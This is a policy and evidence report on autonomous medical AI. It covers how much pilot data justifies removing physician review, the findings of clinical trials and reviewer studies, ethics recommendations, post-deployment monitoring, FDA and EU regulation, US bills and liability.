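John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected to ADVOCATE, telling the press that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises "serious concerns about patient safety". He argued that heart care is complex and that mistakes can be fatal, though he welcomed AI that helps physicians reach more patients. He later made much the same objection to Nolla's acne app.

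Warraich calls the agent a "clinician-extender" that will bring in the human team when needed. This answers only part of the objection, because the supervisor is meant to spare clinicians from approving most actions. ARPA-H also tells applicants in its FAQ that "more automation is preferred" for both the clinical agent and the supervisor. Whyte and ARPA-H disagree about whether software can provide the oversight. The second round of tests should give the first useful evidence on this question.

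The American Heart Association supported the programme from the start, but said it doesn't see AI as a replacement for cardiologists. Its support is less independent now that it is a partner in the Duke consortium. Atman is also linked to the consortium through Robert Califf, a former FDA head who founded DCRI and joined Atman's advisory board in November. Califf says AI should meet the same standard as any medical intervention, including rigorous evidence and continued monitoring. These links are another reason to have Johns Hopkins evaluate the agents separately.

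Some cardiologists object that there is no agreed way to validate clinical AI. In comments to the government on clinical AI in general, the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions argued that AI should have to prove its competence as licensed professionals do, through examinations, supervised training and continuing certification (*Cardiology groups to Trump administration*, Cardiovascular Business). ADVOCATE comes fairly close to this, with two examinations and a trial in hospitals. But it doesn't prescribe a method for proving safety; according to the FAQ, applicants should propose whatever safety cases and formal methods they think best.

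Another concern is the relationship between ARPA-H and the FDA. Both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, and ARPA-H can pay the FDA to speed up the development of health technology. Early contact with the FDA should help developers collect the right data. But it could also make it awkward for the FDA to reject an agent it has helped shape for two years, particularly when the government has promised billions in savings.

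The agents may also change during the randomised studies, because ARPA-H wants developers to be able to update them remotely using feedback from patients and clinicians. Dangerous faults should be fixed at once, even during a trial. But if a developer releases three updates in a year, the study's results will average four versions of the agent, and patients will go on to use the version with the least follow-up.

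## How much evidence is needed before physician review is removed

Nolla's acne pilot can end prior review after as few as 100 patients, and Doctronic's renewal pilot can end it for a group of drugs after 250 prescriptions. If no patient is seriously harmed in that time, the system may be very safe, or the pilot may have been too small to reveal a rare harm.

### What a clean record proves

If a system seriously harms a share p of its patients and the risks are independent, the chance that none of n patients is seriously harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1%, a pilot with 100 patients would still have a 37% chance of causing no serious harm.

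If no harm occurs in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the true harm rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Statisticians usually set this bound at the harm rate p that would produce n cases without harm only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Patients, none seriously harmed | Upper bound on the harm rate | Serious harms at that rate among 100,000 patients |
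|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The sample sizes in the first four rows are about the same as those in the early stages in Utah. The true rates are probably far below these bounds. Common sense is enough to rule out a serious harm rate of 1.2% for allergy tablets, but not for a blood thinner.

A target of one serious harm in 10,000 patients therefore requires at least about 30,000 cases with no serious harm. If one patient is seriously harmed, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. A system that only just met the target would seriously harm three patients in 30,000 on average, so it would have only a 5% chance of harming none. To have an 80% chance of harming none, a system would need a true rate of about one in 130,000.

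The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harm. If only half are noticed, the pilot needs 60,000 patients. An absence of harm with one drug is also weak evidence that another is safe. If 20 of 1,250 patients take apixaban and none of them bleeds, the upper bound on the bleeding rate for that drug is still about 14%.

### Why agreement with doctors is a weak test

Because serious harm is rare, Utah relies heavily on concordance, the share of a system's decisions that physicians agree with, to decide when the system can advance. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 decisions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. In a pilot of 100 decisions, a system with a true rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance of scoring 95 or more, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would have about a 38% chance of scoring below 95. With 950 agreements in 1,000 decisions,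 the range narrows to roughly 93.5% to 96%.

Even with a larger sample, the rate of agreement with physicians can mislead because most requests are safe. If physicians would approve 97 of 100 renewals, a program that approves everything agrees with them 97% of the time, yet it lets all three unsafe renewals through. A more careful system that stops those three but also escalates five safe ones would agree only 95% of the time.

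Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, would give the approve-everything program a score of zero. A more direct solution is to test the system on renewals it should refuse. If it refuses 100 out of 100, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 3%. Finding 100 such cases would take about 3,300 ordinary requests, so developers would probably have to build most of the test from old records.

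### AI Consult: better decisions, similar outcomes

Measuring what happens to patients is an alternative to measuring agreement, but it is much harder. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from 2025 at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. The trial tested AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what a clinician entered in the medical record and then showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice on diagnosis and treatment.

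The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomised 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The officers could ignore its advice, so the tool was decision support.

In 2,000 visits reviewed by an expert panel, the officers' odds of choosing an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. AI Consult may have prevented some failures, but the trial couldn't confirm it.

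Most patients had infections and other common complaints. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many such conditions get better by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

Serious events were even rarer. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. Under the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from four events per 1,000 patients to three.

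The researchers describe the tool as safe in their summary, but they warn that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety, because the trial had no non-inferiority margin for harm. The warning matters more for autonomous AI, which would act without a clinician who could reject bad advice, as the Kenyan patients had.

### The argument for leaving the physician out

All of this assumes that a reviewing physician makes care safer. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that this assumption may soon be wrong. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks:

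- drawing out the relevant information from patients
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease

An essay argues that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, adding a human to correct it usually makes the results worse. Much of its support comes from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), working together improved results when the humans were better than the AI and lowered them when the AI was better. In one medical study, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians who used it. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

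One explanation is that experts tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Another is that physicians may lose skills they no longer practise, which would make them worse reviewers.

The evidence on individual tasks is strong in simulations but limited in real care, as the essay acknowledges. The essay also cites the Stanford insulin trial, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). But the software in that trial only applied rules that physicians had set, so the trial is poor evidence that AI has better judgement than physicians.

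Two of the four authors would profit from autonomous care. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to check which studies the paper left out, though it doesn't refute the argument. The paper sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That seems fair, since newer models are much better.

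### How the medical associations replied

In the same week, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that keeps physicians central to care. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He also argued that performing a diagnostic task isn't the same as practising medicine.

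Two weeks later the American College of Physicians published an ethics paper. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the paper treats AI as "augmented" intelligence, which should operate under independent clinical judgement. Both associations have an interest in the outcome, because they represent people whose work the software might replace.

Whyte is right that medicine involves more than five cognitive tasks, but a system that renews prescriptions performs only that task. His reply also doesn't address the evidence that a reviewer can lower accuracy on it.

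Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a better reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He accepts that AI may do better on measurable steps such as choosing tests, but points out that improving such steps has often failed to improve patients' health, citing the Kenyan trial as an example. The same objection applies to physician review, because no trial in this report has shown that a physician's approval improves outcomes either.

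### What reviewing physicians miss

A study of dermatology questions gives an idea of how many errors a reviewer catches. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own.

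The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer 17 times. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the physician thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with two of the 25 where no source seemed to support it.

The study's counts also imply how CORA would have done without the physicians.

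| Physician's final answer | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), about five percentage points better than the physicians who used it. As reviewers, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors but added 67 new ones. This fits the *JAMA* argument well, even though CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards.

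However, the table counts every wrong answer equally. The physicians made care safer if the 31 errors they corrected would have put patients in hospital and the 67 new ones only meant a second-best choice of cream, but they made it more dangerous if the reverse was true. Trials of physician review should therefore count severe errors separately.

The Kenyan clinicians made the opposite mistake by often ignoring good advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult gave a red alert. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but the clinicians followed it fully in only 195. The panel judged the clinicians' responses unjustified in 716 cases.

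A pilot could test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue. Removing the reviewers would be a considerable loss if they caught 90 of 100 planted errors, but if they caught only 30, the state could either drop the review or keep it and improve it. Letting reviewers overrule the AI only for a stated safety reason might help, because it would stop them from replacing a good decision with a slightly worse one they prefer.

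### What an ethical trial should include

*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, August 2026) presents recommendations from a panel of 14 American experts in fields such as ophthalmology, law and patient advocacy. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer surveys, see the group's results and then discuss them. The panel's example was the trial of autonomous eye screening in young people with diabetes.

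The study makes nine recommendations. They fall into four groups:

- **Data and bias:** compare the training data with the patients in the trial, and set in advance how large a difference between groups would stop deployment.
- **Setting:** run the trial in the kinds of clinic that will use the AI, and look for barriers that could make it work worse for some patients.
- **Patients:** involve them in the design, and explain the AI's role and any other use of their data when asking for consent.
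- **Comparison and consequences:** compare the AI with current care, check whether patients can get the follow-up it recommends, and consider who bears the costs.

Nine of the 25 young people whom the eye software flagged in that trial didn't see an eye doctor within six months. Panellists disagreed about how much this should count against the software. Some thought a diagnosis was valuable by itself, while others worried about finding disease in people who couldn't get treatment.

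They also disagreed about whether trials of AI differ much from other trials. One difference they discussed is that an AI's results at one site may not hold at another. Most agreed that trials should first compare AI with the care an ophthalmologist would provide.

The recommendations don't specify a number of patients or a safe error rate. The panel discussed eye screening, so it may have missed problems specific to prescribing. Michael Abramoff, who co-wrote the study, is a director of Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR. Risa Wolf, another co-author, led the trial in young people.

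### Monitoring after review ends

Pilots are unlikely to include 30,000 patients, so evidence about rare harm has to come mostly from monitoring in ordinary use. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals monitor what a model does across all its tasks instead of monitoring each task separately.

Suppose a hospital uses the same model to adjust drugs for blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease, and the model occasionally overlooks an old potassium test. Staff in each programme might see one or two such errors a month and dismiss them as bad luck. Someone who reviewed the errors from all three programmes together would be more likely to spot the pattern and could fix the fault in all of them.

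Kellogg and colleagues propose that a second AI screen outputs frequently and cheaply, and that people review the cases it flags. They accept that the second AI also needs testing, and that very risky uses will probably still need human oversight and monitoring of their own. Hospitals would still need to check random samples for errors that both models miss, and hospital records could show whether patients later bled or fainted.

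Monitoring also needs a stopping rule. Suppose a system has treated 1,000 patients without serious harm, but its true rate of serious harm is 0.3%. If nobody stopped it, it would seriously harm about 90 of the next 30,000 patients. Under a rule to stop after the third confirmed harm, the system would treat about 1,000 more patients on average. But if the developer hears about only one harm in ten, the system would treat about 10,000 more and seriously harm about 30 of them before it was stopped.

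If a developer replaces the model every three months, each version needs 10,000 patients a month to reach 30,000 before the next update. Smaller services could repeat the offline tests after every update, but they wouldn't have direct evidence about rare harm from the new version.

### What regulators ask for

*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports a speech in which Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He said, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

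#### The FDA

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. On this scale, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

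Developers would first test the finished product on a wide range of tasks, including when to escalate. Sending everyone to an emergency department would count as a failure. They would then confirm the results by one or more of five methods, listed here from least to most rigorous:

1. Run the software on data from past patients.
2. Run it in shadow mode with current patients.
3. Test it with actors playing patients.
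4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The FDA doesn't expect every product to need the last of these. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency also doesn't specify which level of risk would require which method. The firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

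The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorising a product in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI products cleared, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients. The number of patients needed for a trial partly supports this position, because no company will run a 30,000-patient trial of an acne app. But accepting more uncertainty before launch moves risk from the company to its first patients, so it makes sense only where mistakes are mild or monitoring would catch them quickly.

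Existing policy also gives developers an incentive to keep a doctor involved. Under FDA guidance updated in January 2026, decision-support software can fall outside device regulation if it lets a physician independently review the basis for its recommendation, according to *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by a physician who works for an AI company. Autonomous software has no such exemption. A company that keeps a hurried reviewer might therefore face less scrutiny than one that removes the reviewer and does more testing.

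#### The European Union

EU law doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the risk class depends on how badly a wrong output could hurt the patient, and products in the higher classes need certification from an independent body. ChestLink and DERM got European marks for autonomous use through this process.

The EU's AI Act also requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee and stop them, which is weaker than requiring prior physician review. The EU has been reconsidering how and when this requirement should apply to medical devices.

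#### Bills in the United States

The *Healthy Technology Act*, which David Schweikert introduced in the House in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber under federal law. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, the state must authorise the AI to prescribe, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah can meet only the first condition by itself. The bill had no cosponsors in April 2026 and was still in committee that summer.

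Senator Bill Cassidy's broader draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would define which health AI products the FDA oversees, let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis and create a way to pay for AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Cassidy was taking comments until 1 December.

State bills differ on whether AI may act without human supervision. Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on health AI in the first half of 2026, and that governors had signed 33 by the end of July. In March, Iowa House lawmakers advanced a bill to license AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A Pennsylvania bill would instead require a human decision-maker for critical clinical decisions. It passed a House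 committee in May, according to WPXI's *Allegheny County representative pushing for law to rein in AI*.

### Who pays for a mistake

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, has asked who is liable if a prescription renewal harms a patient, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not the board. American law has no settled answer, and a physician who signs hundreds of AI decisions may be liable for errors they had no time to find.

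If physician review is removed, the developer is the obvious party to pay for injuries, as the maker of IDx-DR has already agreed to do. That could discourage developers from removing review too early. Suppose an AI seriously harms one patient per 10,000 prescription renewals and each injured patient receives $400,000. Compensation would average $40 per renewal, ten times Doctronic's $4 fee. To keep this cost below the fee, the company would need a serious harm rate under one in 100,000. But many injured patients never sue, and some never find out what caused the injury, so the real incentive is much weaker.

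The EU is making some claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. A patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

### From offline tests to monitored use

A reasonable sequence would start with tests that can't hurt anyone and let the software act alone only near the end.

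| Step | What it can establish | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test, with many cases the AI should refuse | Whether it makes common errors and stops when it should | The pass marks, and whether another AI may do the grading |
| Shadow use with current patients | Whether it copes with real records and confused answers | How many cases are enough |
| Prior review, with planted errors | How many mistakes the reviewers catch and add | Whether the company may choose the reviewers |
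| Randomised trial of AI with and without review | Whether patients do worse when the reviewer is gone | Which uses need such a trial |
| Retrospective review of every case, with a stopping rule | Whether moderately rare harms occur | Whether this can replace a randomised trial |
| Monitored use, with samples and hospital records | Whether very rare harms occur | Who runs it, and what an update should trigger |

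Utah, ARPA-H and the FDA's paper all tie greater independence to more evidence, and all expect checks to continue afterwards. The Kenyan researchers were similarly gradual with a tool that only gave advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports that they reviewed 1,469 past records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that the clinics also studied the tool across 39,849 visits before the randomised trial.

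The evidence needed for each step should depend on how much harm a mistake could cause. For acne creams, a good offline test, a few hundred reviewed cases and careful monitoring are probably enough, because most mistakes are mild and reversible. For blood thinners or heart-failure drugs, a few hundred cases without errors are far too few, and a randomised trial seems necessary.

Such a trial is feasible if the outcome is common. Suppose 10% of heart-failure patients are hospitalized during the study, and the researchers will accept an increase of at most two percentage points when the reviewer is removed. They would need about 3,500 patients in each group. That is nearly three times the size of Kaiser's planned trial, but a large health system could easily recruit that many. The trial still couldn't rule out a small increase in deaths.

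The deepest disagreement is over whether any result would justify removing the physician. Public Citizen's principle that a clinician should be accountable for every renewal rules out removal, and the medical associations also want physicians to stay involved. Emanuel and his co-authors expect the reviewer to eventually make care less safe. A trial that randomised patients to AI with or without a reviewer would test both sides' claims about safety, but it wouldn't settle whether patients are entitled to have a human decide.
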